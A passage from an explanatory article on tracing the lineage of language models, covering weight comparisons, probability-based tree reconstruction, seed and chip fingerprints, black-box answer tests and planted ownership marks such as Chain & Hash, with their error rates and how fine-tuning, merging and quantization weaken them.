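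The rule can also fail when the third model is a grandchild. Suppose someone trains C further and gets G, at (1, 1). Measured from B, the changes to C and G have a cosine of 0.71. Measured from C, the changes to B and G have a cosine of 0, so the rule would wrongly identify C as the parent of B. A similar problem may explain two of the study's 73 errors, which involve OpenThinker-Agent-v1 and OpenThinker-Agent-v1-SFT. The study treats both as direct children of Qwen3-8B because that is what their uploaders declared on Hugging Face. But their names suggest that one was trained from the other, and their changes from Qwen3-8B have a cosine of 0.9985.

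Most of the families in the study consist of a base and its direct children, so the accuracy on deeper trees is unknown. If an examiner already knows the base, a related rule can order the models in a single chain. For each model, the rule averages the overlap between the direction back to the base and the directions to the other models. With three equal and unrelated rounds of training, the averages would be 0 for the first model, 0.35 for the second and 0.70 for the third. The rule correctly ordered all five chains that the researchers trained.

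The test also assumes that one of the two models is the other's parent. Given two siblings, it will still identify one as the parent. Both siblings should have high overlaps, but recognising this requires a threshold. A threshold calibrated on other families achieved a balanced accuracy of 82.4%.

Pruning can also make the test give wrong answers. When the researchers removed the smallest 10% of weights from every descendant of GPT-2, accuracy with one witness fell to 53%. When they removed 30%, it fell to 18%, so the test was usually wrong. Pruning probably removes many of the same weights from each sibling, so the siblings share a change that did not come from their training. The researchers did not test deliberate tampering.

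### Rebuilding a tree from probabilities

Researchers cannot compare weights when a model is available only through a service. Some services return the probabilities that a model assigns to given answers, and *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses these instead.

Fine-tuning on a task makes the answers in its training data more probable, and later descendants tend to inherit the increase. The method takes the average log-probability per token and calculates how much it changes from a candidate parent $f$ to a model $m$ on each task. If $f$ is the true parent, one task should show a large gain and the rest should show almost no change. Any other relative should show gains on several tasks or a loss on at least one. The score for the link is

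$$s(f \to m) = \delta_{(1)} - \max\left(\delta_{(2)}, |\delta_{\min}|\right)$$

where $\delta_{(1)}$ and $\delta_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest changes and $\delta_{\min}$ is the lowest.

Suppose a developer trained a base model on maths, then trained the result on translation. With invented but plausible numbers, the scores might be:

| Proposed link | Change on maths | Change on translation | Change on summaries | Score |
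|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths model to translator (true) | −0.05 | +0.50 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Base model to translator | +0.45 | +0.50 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Translator to maths model | +0.05 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.45 |

The base model gets a low score because it is two steps away, and the reversed link gets a negative score because the translation skill would have to disappear. A program then finds the tree with the highest total score.

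Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models, starting from versions of Llama and Qwen with 3 or 8 billion weights. The method found the right parent for 74% of models when given examples from the actual training data. A simpler version lists the tasks each model seems to have learned and looks for a parent with one fewer. It reached 84%, but it needs a threshold. Naming the base as every model's parent would have scored 32%.

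On similar examples outside the training data, accuracy fell to 56% for the main method and 50% for the simpler one. The probabilities apparently depend more on whether a model was trained on particular examples than on its skill at the task. An outsider investigating Clerk would probably not have Harbour's contracts, so the lower figures are more realistic there.

Even these figures assume, generously, that the examiner knows the base model and every task anyone used, and that no intermediate model is missing. When the researchers estimated the base as well, they got it right for 22 of the 25 trees with training examples and for 15 without them. Weight distance found every link in every tree, but not its direction. Once the base is known, the directions follow, because every link must point away from it. Path inference is therefore mainly useful when the weights are unavailable.

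### Traces of the starting weights

A single number called the seed completely determines the random-looking weights that a model starts with. If enough of these starting weights survive training, an examiner can look for the seed that produced them.

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, applied this idea to investigate which chips Chinese companies had used. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* attributes six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China.

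The chip matters because it affects where each random number goes. A graphics processor divides the work among many threads, each with its own sequence of numbers. With three threads, the first fills positions 1, 4 and 7, but with four, it fills 1, 5 and 9. According to *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026), NVIDIA's older Hopper chips use 270,336 threads for a large model, while the two Blackwell layouts use 303,104 and 311,296.

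Training overwrites most of the starting values, but some barely change, such as those for words that never appeared in the training data. Others keep a faint correlation with their starting values. The researchers searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that best reproduced these traces, then checked it on weights they had left out of the search.

With so many combinations tried, some strong-looking matches are bound to occur by chance. The report measures matches in sigma, the number of standard deviations above the average expected from chance. For ordinary random noise, the best of 6 trillion attempts would typically be a little over 7 sigma, and Unemployment Labs puts the expected maximum at about 8. The strongest matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The method's results also agreed with the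 developers' statements for all 24 models whose hardware they had disclosed.

The most useful result for lineage is that Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3. The report suggests that K3.1-Pro may be a checkpoint of K3 with further post-training, which seems likely, but Moonshot could also have reused the seed for a separate training run. Comparing the two models' weights should distinguish these cases. The weights of a further-trained checkpoint would normally be very close to K3's, whereas two full training runs from the same seed would share little more than faint traces of their starting values.

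A shared seed doesn't reveal which model came first either, but a newly added part can be more informative. Most of the weights in Kimi K2.7-Code match Hopper, but a small part matches Blackwell. This suggests that Moonshot added something to an existing model.

The report lists several limits to its claims about chips. A company could create the starting weights on one type of chip and train the model on another. The traces also don't show where the chips were, how the company got access to them or whether anyone broke export law. A specially configured AMD chip can produce the same layouts. The researchers ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where 363 of 377 distinguishing values matched NVIDIA and none matched AMD. For the other five models, they consider it very unlikely but haven't ruled it out. They confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.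 These limits don't affect the finding that K3 and K3.1-Pro share a seed.

### Evidence from outside the weights

Release dates are the easiest evidence to find. K3 came out in July 2026 and K3.1-Pro in November, so if one descends from the other, K3 is almost certainly the parent. Dates are less reliable between rival companies, because a release date shows only that a model existed by then. Harbour could have finished Clerk a year before publishing it. A signed entry in a public log has the same limitation, although it is harder to backdate.

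Earlier checkpoints are better evidence. If Alder's maker trained it from scratch, the maker should have a series of checkpoints leading from random weights to the finished model. If Alder came from Clerk, its maker would have no genuine checkpoints from before Alder branched off. Signatures that the maker logged during training would make it hard to invent such a series after a dispute began. Training logs can support the checkpoints, as they did for Upstage.

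A company may also make the opposite false claim, that someone else's successful model came from its own. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, consider a claimant who presents a close relative, such as the model's grandparent, as its parent. They propose a check that uses the parent's starting weights and a set of test data. They assume the hosting platform keeps the parent's records, so that the claimant cannot alter them.

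If an outsider can recover a model's seed and layout from its published weights, they can regenerate the starting weights, so having those starting weights no longer proves who trained the model. A copy that the developer deposited with a third party before release would still be good evidence.

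## Recognising a model from its answers

If Harbour offered Clerk only through a website, Alder's owner would have to compare Clerk's answers with Alder's. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the owner would need to know how much agreement would be unusual between unrelated models.

### Comparing the next word

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena devised a simple test, in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, that uses only the first token of each answer. Alder's owner could apply it to Clerk as follows:

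1. Write prompts that break off where many continuations are possible, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile".
2. Send the prompts to Clerk, to Alder and to several control models, which are similar models that the owner knows are not Clerk's ancestors.
3. Record the first token that each model produces, then calculate how often Clerk's token matches Alder's and how often it matches each control's.
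4. Test whether Clerk agrees with Alder significantly more often than with every control.

A prompt such as "To be or not to" would be useless, since nearly every model continues it with "be".

Suppose the owner sends 100 prompts. Clerk gives the same token as Alder 70 times, and the same token as the four controls 45, 48, 50 and 52 times. Let $\mu$ be the rate of agreement with Alder, $\mu_i$ the rate with control $i$, $\bar p$ the average of the two rates and $T$ the number of prompts. The gap, measured in standard errors, is

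$$z_i = \frac{\mu-\mu_i}{\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)/T}}$$

For the closest control, this is $0.18/0.069 \approx 2.6$, which gives a p-value of 0.0045.

The researchers correct for multiple comparisons with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and sets stricter limits for the lower ones. With $m$ comparisons and an overall error rate of 5%, the limit for the $k$th p-value is $0.05/(m-k+1)$.

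| Clerk's agreement with the control | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0002 | 0.0125 |
| 48% | 0.0008 | 0.0167 |
| 50% | 0.0019 | 0.025 |
| 52% | 0.0045 | 0.05 |

All four p-values are within their limits, so the test identifies Alder as Clerk's parent. The correction is stricter than necessary, because the owner accepts Alder only if every comparison succeeds, so one lucky result would not be enough.

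### How well it works

Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. One benchmark had 100 fine-tuned models with 1 to 4 billion weights, and the other had 383 derivatives with fewer than 1 billion. For each of these models, the test either picked a parent from all the original models in the benchmark or reported that it had found none.

| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
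|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90% to 95% and recall 80% to 90%. Every model in the first benchmark had a parent among the candidates, which makes high precision easier to achieve.

More data made the test less precise because the p-value measures whether Clerk is unusually similar to Alder, which can be true of unrelated models. Suppose Clerk descends from none of the candidates, but agrees with one of them 52% of the time and with the next closest 48%. With 100 prompts, this gap would usually not be significant. With 3,000, a typical p-value would be 0.001, and the test would wrongly identify the first candidate as the parent.

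The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on the larger models and below 10% on the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and programming models. If Alder were a programming model and all the controls were general ones, any other programming model would look like its descendant. If a control were itself an unknown descendant of Alder, the test would miss a real descendant, because Clerk would agree with that control about as often as with Alder.

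The owner can ask Clerk fewer questions by first testing prompts on the known models and keeping those on which the models disagree. This gave similar accuracy with 500 prompts instead of 3,000, but the p-values then lose their formal guarantee.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, describe a pair of models for which the test gives the wrong answer. The research group EleutherAI trained Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-1.4B-deduped separately, the first on a collection of text and the second on the same collection with duplicates removed. The two models agreed on 79.8% of prompts, while Pythia-1.4B and one of its own fine-tunes agreed on only 77.1%. Ten control models agreed with Pythia-1.4B on 49% to 65% of prompts. The test would therefore wrongly identify the two models as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The prompts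 came from text that the models had probably trained on, which may have increased their agreement. Even so, the example shows that a tiny p-value does not rule out shared data as the explanation.

### Prompts made for one model

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces ordinary sentences with prompts tailored to a particular base model. Its method, LLMPrint, picks two words, then uses a program with access to the base model's weights to adjust the end of a prompt until the model is slightly more likely to begin its answer with the first word than the second. The program also makes other words unlikely, so that they don't interfere with the comparison.

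If $m$ is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two words, the program tries to minimise

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} + \alpha|m|$$

The first term rewards a strong preference for the first word, and the second penalises a strong preference for either word. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, for example, the total is lowest when the first word is 1.5 times as likely as the second. A slight preference is useful because it depends on the details of one model's weights, whereas many models might share a strong preference.

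The owner prepares about 300 such prompts and counts how many of the preferences also appear in the suspect model. Unrelated models will match some by chance, so the owner sets the threshold by testing models known to be unrelated. If those models matched 52% of the preferences on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a threshold three standard deviations higher would be 64%, or 192 of 300.

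Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint by comparing five base models with 463 fine-tuned or otherwise post-trained models and 230 quantized ones. Using only text answers, LLMPrint detected 87% to 96% of the post-trained descendants, depending on the base model, and 81% to 98% of the quantized ones. It wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated models as descendants. TRAP, an older method that also uses specially designed prompts, wrongly flagged half of the unrelated post-trained models when the base was Llama 3 8B.

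The unrelated models in the main experiment all descended from the other four base models. Ruling them out is easier than distinguishing two models trained separately on nearly the same text, like the Pythia pair, so the false positive rate could be higher in a real dispute between models with similar training data.

Preparing 300 prompts for Llama 3 8B took about 60 hours on one graphics card. If the suspect's service returns only text, the owner has to send each prompt about 100 times to estimate which word is more likely, for a total of 30,000 queries. The prompts must also stay secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to avoid detection. Nearly all the suspects remained detectable when the developer knew only the general method. As in tests of internal states, this secrecy prevents the accused developer from checking the evidence.

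### Models with several ancestors

Clerk might descend from Alder, and Alder from an earlier open model. A test that looks for a single best match would find at most one of these two ancestors. The method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead produces a list of likely ancestors with a stated confidence level.

Their program measures how closely each candidate's answers match Clerk's and finds the closest candidate. To test whether a candidate could look that close by chance, it shuffles the similarity scores among the candidates separately for each prompt and repeats this 1,000 times. If the closest candidate stands out more in the real scores than in at least 95% of the shuffles, the program adds it to the list, removes it from the candidates and starts again. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out.

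The benchmark contained 455 models with up to 3 billion weights. When two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list included both of them 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. The experiments used 100,000 prompts, although performance levelled off between 15,000 and 70,000, depending on the number of ancestors.

The list is meant to contain every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. The mathematical guarantee accounts for chance in the choice of prompts and holds as the number of prompts becomes very large. More prompts would not help if Clerk no longer resembled its ancestor, or show whether an unusually similar candidate was an ancestor or had merely learned from the same data.

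Qiu and colleagues also suggest using the p-value from the first round as a "non-infringement score", with a high value supporting a developer's claim of independence. The score averaged above 0.85 when the candidates included no ancestors and close to zero when they did. The score is useful for deciding which models to investigate, but Harbour could get a high one by training Clerk heavily enough.

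### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of shared data by testing for the order of a model's training examples, which separate training runs do not share. Models tend to memorise recent examples better than earlier ones, so if Clerk descends from Alder, it should predict text from late in Alder's training slightly better than text from early on.

Alder's owner would take a random sample of $n$ training examples and record the position $t_i$ of each one in the training run. The owner would then measure the probability that Clerk assigns to each example $x_i$, and divide it by the probability from an unrelated reference model, because some text is easy for any model to predict. The test statistic is the rank correlation

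$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}_{\text{rank}}\left(\ln\frac{P_{\text{Clerk}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{ref}}(x_i)},\; t_i\right)$$

Developers normally shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model should not systematically favour later examples, even if it trained on exactly the same text. The p-value is therefore exact, like the one from shuffling a model's hidden units. When the researchers tested Pythia-1.4B-deduped against the training order of Pythia-1.4B, the p-value was 0.96. The test correctly detected no connection between the two models, which the next-word comparison would confuse.

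The correlation is usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a large sample to detect it. For an unrelated model, $\rho\sqrt{n}$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution. A correlation of 0.01 therefore gives a p-value of 0.16 with 10,000 examples, which is too high to count as evidence, and a p-value below $10^{-22}$ with a million.

The researchers applied the test to fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families whose developers published the training data in the order it was used. The p-value was $10^{-8}$ or lower for 25 of 29 Pythia fine-tunes and below 0.0001 for all 12 OLMo models. The test also showed that the model distributed as Pythia-2.8B-deduped is probably mislabelled. It matched the order of the original data with a p-value of about $10^{-60}$ but showed no trace of the deduplicated data's order.

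The main obstacle is that many companies don't publish their training data, for commercial reasons or because of possible copyright claims, so only the developer could run the test. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the training order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, and let outsiders run the test on that part.

The number of queries is another obstacle. The researchers estimate that 8 million short sequences are typically enough for a p-value below 0.001, at a cost of about $180 at the May 2025 price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. But each sequence requires seven queries, for a total of 56 million. At 100 queries a second, they would take six and a half days, and the provider would probably notice. The test can also work when a service returns only text. In one experiment with OLMo 7B, a single query for each of 3 million passages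 gave a p-value of 0.00016.

A low p-value shows that Clerk is connected to Alder's particular training run. It doesn't quite establish that Clerk contains Alder's weights, because a model distilled from Alder's answers would also depend on that run and could in principle show the same pattern.

The task is much harder if the owner cannot query the suspect and has only text that it produced. One version of the test looks for phrases that match particular stages of the training data, and needed several hundred thousand tokens even for an unmodified Pythia model. Another retrains the last part of the model on reshuffled data and checks whether the text fits the original better than the retrained copies. With small models, this version needed only 320 tokens, but it stopped working once the suspect was trained further on about 1% as much data as the original.

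### Nemotron and Qwen

Chang and colleagues wanted to know whether a model still shows signs of its origin after another company trains it further and releases it under a new name. NVIDIA's Nemotron models were suitable because NVIDIA documents which started from Qwen's weights, which from Llama's and which from its own. If the methods worked, the models that started from Qwen's weights should resemble Qwen most.

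The study used methods from two companies. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compared the weights of 184 models, including 37 Nemotron models, and found the 15 most similar to each one. VAIL, which makes behavioural fingerprints, provided the behavioural comparison of 1,159 models described earlier. Its method feeds the same tokens to every model and summarises the scores each model gives to possible next tokens. It therefore measures behaviour, but it needs those scores, which a chat window doesn't provide.

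Qwen models are common in both catalogues, so some would appear among the neighbours of almost any model. Chang and colleagues allowed for this by dividing Qwen's share of the neighbours by its share of the catalogue, a ratio they call enrichment.

| Documented source of the Nemotron weights | Qwen share of neighbours, comparing weights | Qwen share of neighbours, comparing behaviour |
|---|---|---|
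| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen share of the catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

For the models with Qwen weights, the enrichment was $20.9/12.0 = 1.74$ using weights (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.02) and $28.1/14.9 = 1.89$ using behaviour (1.53 to 2.24). Comparing weights put the three groups in the expected order (p = 0.00001), as comparing behaviour had. Models from Google and Meta, which have no documented Qwen weights, had no more Qwen neighbours than the catalogue average in either comparison, and Meta's had far fewer.

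For a single model, the difference is small. An enrichment of 1.74 means that a Nemotron model with Qwen weights had about three Qwen models among its 15 nearest neighbours, compared with about two expected from Qwen's share of the catalogue.

Chang and colleagues present the result as agreement with NVIDIA's records, not as independent proof of descent. They used the records to sort the models into groups, so the study could not confirm each model's ancestry separately. If NVIDIA had mislabelled one of them, the averages would barely have changed. The companies also chose what to include in the two catalogues. Cisco therefore treats a fingerprint match as a reason to investigate. Its rules require official documentation, verified checkpoints or an authoritative third-party analysis for a formal claim that one model descends from another.

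### Resemblance without shared weights

The middle row of the table suggests another reason for caution. The Nemotron models that NVIDIA trained from scratch had almost exactly the share of Qwen neighbours that the catalogue would predict when Cisco compared weights, but 1.37 times as many when VAIL compared behaviour. NVIDIA says it has used Qwen models to generate synthetic training text, which could have made its models answer more like Qwen without giving them any of Qwen's weights. Chang and colleagues mention this kind of influence as a possible explanation, but they cannot rule out differences between the catalogues or chance, because VAIL's catalogue had only ten such models and Cisco's had nine.

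Distillation can have a stronger effect, because the student learns directly from the teacher's answers. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to structure its conclusions in an unusual way when answering questions on one subject, then distilled it into a student. The student's answers passed the test for that structure even when only 5% of its training examples were on that subject. A behavioural test that detects this kind of copying may suit an owner whose licence forbids distillation, but it does not show that the student contains the owner's weights.

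Models can also become similar without any contact between their developers. Two companies might train on the same public websites or aim for high scores on the same benchmarks. Nikolić and colleagues point out that two independent models for medical diagnosis may give similar answers simply because they do the same job.

An effect called subliminal learning seemed to offer a way to separate shared weights from other causes of resemblance. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a teacher model could pass on a trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, through unrelated data. When they trained a student model on lists of numbers the teacher had written, the student came to prefer the same animal. In most of their experiments, this happened only when the teacher and student had started from the same base model. The numbers apparently carried a signal that only a model with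 similar weights could pick up.

If this effect were reliable, an examiner could give a model a trait and test whether a suspect acquired it from the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect is fragile. It was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on whether the student had the same background instructions in training and testing. A failed transfer would therefore be weak evidence that two models had different origins. The examiner would also have to train the suspect, which is impossible for someone who can only send it questions.

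### When fine-tuning hides the parent

Heavier fine-tuning makes a black-box test more likely to miss a true descendant, because it changes more of the answers that the test compares. If further training reduced Clerk's agreement with Alder from 70% to 55%, while the closest control's agreement stayed at 52%, a test with 1,000 prompts would typically give a p-value of 0.09 and miss the connection. With 3,000 prompts, the p-value would be about 0.01, but a test that can detect such a small gap will also flag more unrelated models.

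Nikolić and colleagues suggest this as one cause of their missed descendants but did not measure it. The other studies provide some evidence for it. The training-order test gave its three weakest results on small Pythia fine-tunes that had become much worse at predicting their original training text. The descendants that LLMPrint missed also tended to be damaged models, and those derived from Mistral 7B had lost about 20% on general benchmarks.

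Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to the poor quality of the suspect models rather than a weakness in the fingerprint. That may be true of the models they examined, but a model can change a great deal and still be useful. CodeLlama did, and its parent, Llama 2, could still be identified from its weights but not from its predictions. For a descendant trained that heavily, Alder's owner might need a court or regulator to order access to the weights.

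## Marks planted in a model by its owner

An owner can make even a heavily fine-tuned derivative of a model easier to recognise by training a few unusual answers into the model before releasing it. Suppose Alder's maker taught it to reply "Without a doubt" to an odd question about sand mandalas. If Clerk gave the same reply, the maker would have some evidence that Harbour built Clerk from Alder.

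A planted fingerprint is a mark that a model's owner adds to its weights. Unlike a signature file, it is copied along with the weights. Its main drawback compared with fingerprints that nobody planted is that it can't help identify copies that were already in circulation when the owner added it.

### Training a secret answer into a model

Chain & Hash is a well-known design from Microsoft. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, describe roughly these steps:

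1. The owner writes ten questions that ordinary users are very unlikely to ask. They can be strings of random tokens or sensible questions on obscure subjects.
2. Each question gets an answer from a list of 256 short phrases, such as "Sure" and "That's correct".
3. The owner trains the model on many copies of each pair, adding random tokens around the question and varying the background instructions.
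4. The training data also includes ordinary questions with the model's original answers, so that the rest of its behaviour changes as little as possible.
5. Training stops when the model gives every secret answer with a probability of at least 90%.

To test Clerk, the owner asks the ten questions and counts how many replies begin with the right phrase.

Marking a model took between 8 minutes and 10 hours on eight graphics processors. Most benchmark scores changed by less than 2%, although one model lost 6% on school maths. Without the varied instructions, telling a model to talk like a pirate hid the mark. When they were included, marks based on random questions kept more than 99% of their strength under all seven instructions tested, and marks based on sensible questions kept 83% on average.

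### The chance of a lucky match

Suppose an unrelated model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of giving each secret answer. The chance that it gives all ten is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{10} = 10^{-20}$$

Multiplying the chances assumes the guesses are independent, so that a model that gets one answer right is no more likely to get the next one right. This assumption would fail if the owner had chosen "Sure" for all ten questions, because some models might begin with "Sure" whenever a question confuses them. If 1% of unrelated models did this, about 1% would match all ten answers.

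Requiring all ten answers would also miss most real descendants. If fine-tuning left Clerk giving each secret answer 30% of the time, it would give all ten in only 0.0006% of tests, but at least two in 85%. Russinovich and colleagues therefore require only two. If $p$ is the chance of guessing one answer, an unrelated model passes with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{10}-10p(1-p)^9$$

At a guess rate of 1 in 100, an unrelated model has a 0.43% chance of passing, which would give about four false positives among the 950 unrelated models in the earlier example. The researchers found guess rates below 1 in 1,000 in unmarked models. At 1 in 1,000, about one unrelated model in 22,000 would pass.

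### Fixing the answers in advance

A match means nothing if the claimant chose the answers afterwards. Anyone could ask Clerk ten odd questions, write down the replies and call them a secret mark. Chain & Hash prevents this by letting a hash choose the answers. If $Q$ is the full list of questions and $R$ is the list of possible answers, the number of the answer to question $q_i$ is

$$j_i = \text{SHA-256}(q_i, Q, R) \bmod 256$$

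The remainder is the last eight bits of the hash. If they are 00101101, or 45 in decimal, the model must learn answer number 45. Every hash depends on the whole list, so changing one word in one question reassigns all ten answers. If a claimant started from Clerk's replies, a given list of questions would have about one chance in $10^{24}$ of producing all ten. The hash also makes the independence assumption more reasonable, because the owner can't assign the same easy answer to every question.

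The hash protects less well when two matches are enough, because a claimant who tried thousands of lists might find one that passed by luck. A claimant therefore also needs evidence that the mark came first. Russinovich and colleagues settle disputes by testing the earliest public version of the model, which serves as the commitment. If the mark is real, that version should still give nearly all ten answers, far more than luck would produce. The owner could also record a hash of the question list in a public log before release.

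Marks can help show which model came first. If Harbour planted its own mark in Clerk, Alder's maker could find its mark in Clerk, but Harbour would not find its mark in Alder. A third company's model built from Clerk could contain both marks.

To prove the claim, the owner has to reveal all ten questions so that others can check the hashes. Anyone who has seen the questions could then train a model to answer them differently. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with an encoder, a small program that turns ordinary text into scrambled text. A registration authority issues the secret key that sets up the encoder, and the owner trains the model to recover the original text. In a dispute, a judge scrambles a text with the encoder, sends the result to the suspect model and measures how closely the reply matches the original. The judge uses a different text each time, so revealing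 one doesn't give away the mark.

iSeal still worked in every test after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions. It lowered the score of one model, Mistral 7B, from 64% to 55% on a language benchmark, but cost three other models only one to three points. Everyone involved also has to trust the authority and the judge.

### Stories, missing answers and sums of weights

Other designs spread the mark over more of the model. *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on more than 300 short texts about six invented people from two families. To test a suspect model, the owner gives it the first half of each text and measures how much its continuation overlaps with the real second half. The final score is the probability that a randomly chosen family text shows more overlap than a randomly chosen control text. Chance would give 50%, and an unmarked model scored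 55%.

In *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead pick 100 questions that a model answers confidently and train it to stop giving those answers. The owner then counts how many of the usual answers have become very improbable. A weak or damaged model could be mistaken for a marked one, since it might not give the answers either. An unrelated model, Llama 3 8B, assigned the chosen answers an average probability of 38%, compared with 66% for a model that had not yet forgotten them. The researchers set their thresholds using unrelated models to keep false positives near zero.

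LineageMark, from Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *LineageMark*, writes a separate mark into the weights for each company in a chain of derivatives. Each company has a private key, which selects groups of weights and gives every weight in a group a sign $\phi_e$ of +1 or −1. Each group stores one bit, given by the sign of

$$z = \sum_e \phi_e W_e$$

The method stores a bit in the sum of a group of weights, where a positive sum means 1 and a negative sum means 0. Suppose a company wants to store a 1 in a group of 1,000 weights whose sum is −0.1. The method requires the sum to be at least 0.5 from zero, so the company has to raise it by 0.6, or 0.0006 per weight. Later training also changes the weights, but unrelated changes partly cancel in the sum. Random changes of 0.001 per weight would typically move it by only $0.001\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$, far less than the 0.5 needed to flip the bit.

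The mark has 32 bits, stored in several places. A wrong key should recover about half of them by chance. The researchers accept a claim if at least 24 bits match, which random guessing would achieve 0.35% of the time. In their experiment, one of 200 wrong keys passed. A perfect match is much stronger evidence, because the chance of guessing all 32 bits is one in 4.3 billion. The examiner needs the model's weights to check for the marks, and the marks don't show the order in which the companies worked on the model.

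### What ordinary use does to the marks

The figures below come mostly from the designs' own developers. They measure different things, so a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean a stronger mark.

| Mark | After fine-tuning | After merging in equal shares | After quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain & Hash, tested by Russinovich and colleagues | Detectable, sometimes only after many rounds of questions | – | Under 2.5% weaker (8-bit) |
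| Chain & Hash, rebuilt by other teams | 0–60% of answers | 0% of answers | 60–90% of answers (4-bit) |
| KinGuard | 62–100% (55% if unmarked) | Near 100% | – |
| ForgetMark | 87% after 1,000 steps, 23% after 20,000 | 100% | – |
| LineageMark | 100% of bits (about 50% with a wrong key) | – | Over 90% of bits (4-bit) |

LineageMark tested its marks through three rounds of fine-tuning on all the weights, adding a new mark after each round. All four marks were still intact at the end, while an older method often did no better than guessing. But the largest model had only 1.3 billion weights, and the mark lost bits at learning rates of 0.0001 or more.

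A rarely used answer can survive training on unrelated data because the training has little effect on it. In the simplest form of training, one example changes a weight matrix by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, x'^{\top}$$

where $x'$ is the list of numbers that the example sends into the matrix, $g$ describes the error in the output and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the secret question sends in $x$, the output for that question changes by

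$$\Delta W\,x = -\eta\,(x'^{\top}x)\,g$$

The term $x'^{\top}x$ measures the overlap between the two inputs. If $x'$ is (1, 0) and $x$ is (0, 1), the term is zero and the secret answer doesn't change. Real inputs usually overlap a little, so thousands of training steps can gradually erase the mark.

An experiment by Sun and colleagues fits this explanation. Six of ten Chain & Hash answers survived fine-tuning on French conversations, but only one survived fine-tuning on each of two sets of general English instructions. With only ten questions, this is only weak evidence. In the same experiment, a mark that depends on how two turns of a conversation relate survived in all 95 test cases, whatever the training data.

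ForgetMark, by contrast, fades because fine-tuning gradually makes the missing answers probable again, even though the new data isn't meant to teach them. The researchers consider this recovery inherent to unlearning.

Merging weakens a mark more directly. Suppose the marked model and another model both descend from a base with weights $\theta_0$, and differ from it by $\delta_{\text{mark}}$ and $\delta_{\text{other}}$. If the marked model's share of the merge is $\alpha$, the result is

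$$\theta = \theta_0 + \alpha\,\delta_{\text{mark}} + (1-\alpha)\,\delta_{\text{other}}$$

When a marked model is merged with another model, only a fraction $\alpha$ of the change that created the mark remains, where $\alpha$ is the marked model's share of the merge. The secret answer can disappear suddenly as this share falls. Suppose the base model's raw score for an ordinary answer is 6 points higher than for the secret one, and planting the mark adds 10 points to the secret answer. After merging, the secret answer's lead is roughly $10\alpha - 6$, so it is ahead by 1 point when the share is 70% but behind by 1 point when the share is 50%.

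Xu, Zhang and colleagues saw a similar drop when they merged a marked Mistral model with another version of Mistral. The merged model gave 70% of the Chain & Hash answers when the marked model's share was 70%, 10% at a share of 60% and none at 50%. ForgetMark remained detectable at lower shares, with 89% detection at 30% but only 11% at 20%. Its training pushes the usual answers down to a probability of about $10^{-17}$, below the detection threshold of $10^{-3}$, so a fraction of that change can be enough for detection.

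The merging method also matters. With TIES, which discards small changes and resolves conflicts between the rest, Chain & Hash fell to 10% even when the marked model made up 90% of the merge. ForgetMark stayed at 100% throughout.

Quantization usually does less damage. Chain & Hash passed at 4 bits on all three models that Sun and colleagues tested, but a design with 1,024 secret answers failed on two of them.

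### Why papers disagree about Chain & Hash

Russinovich and colleagues found that Chain & Hash survives most fine-tuning, but in eight of nine tests by Xu, Tian and colleagues, the fine-tuned model gave none of the secret answers. In the ninth, it gave 10% of them. Sun and colleagues got one, three, one and six answers out of ten after training on four datasets. Chain & Hash requires at least two answers, so the mark passed in two of those four tests.

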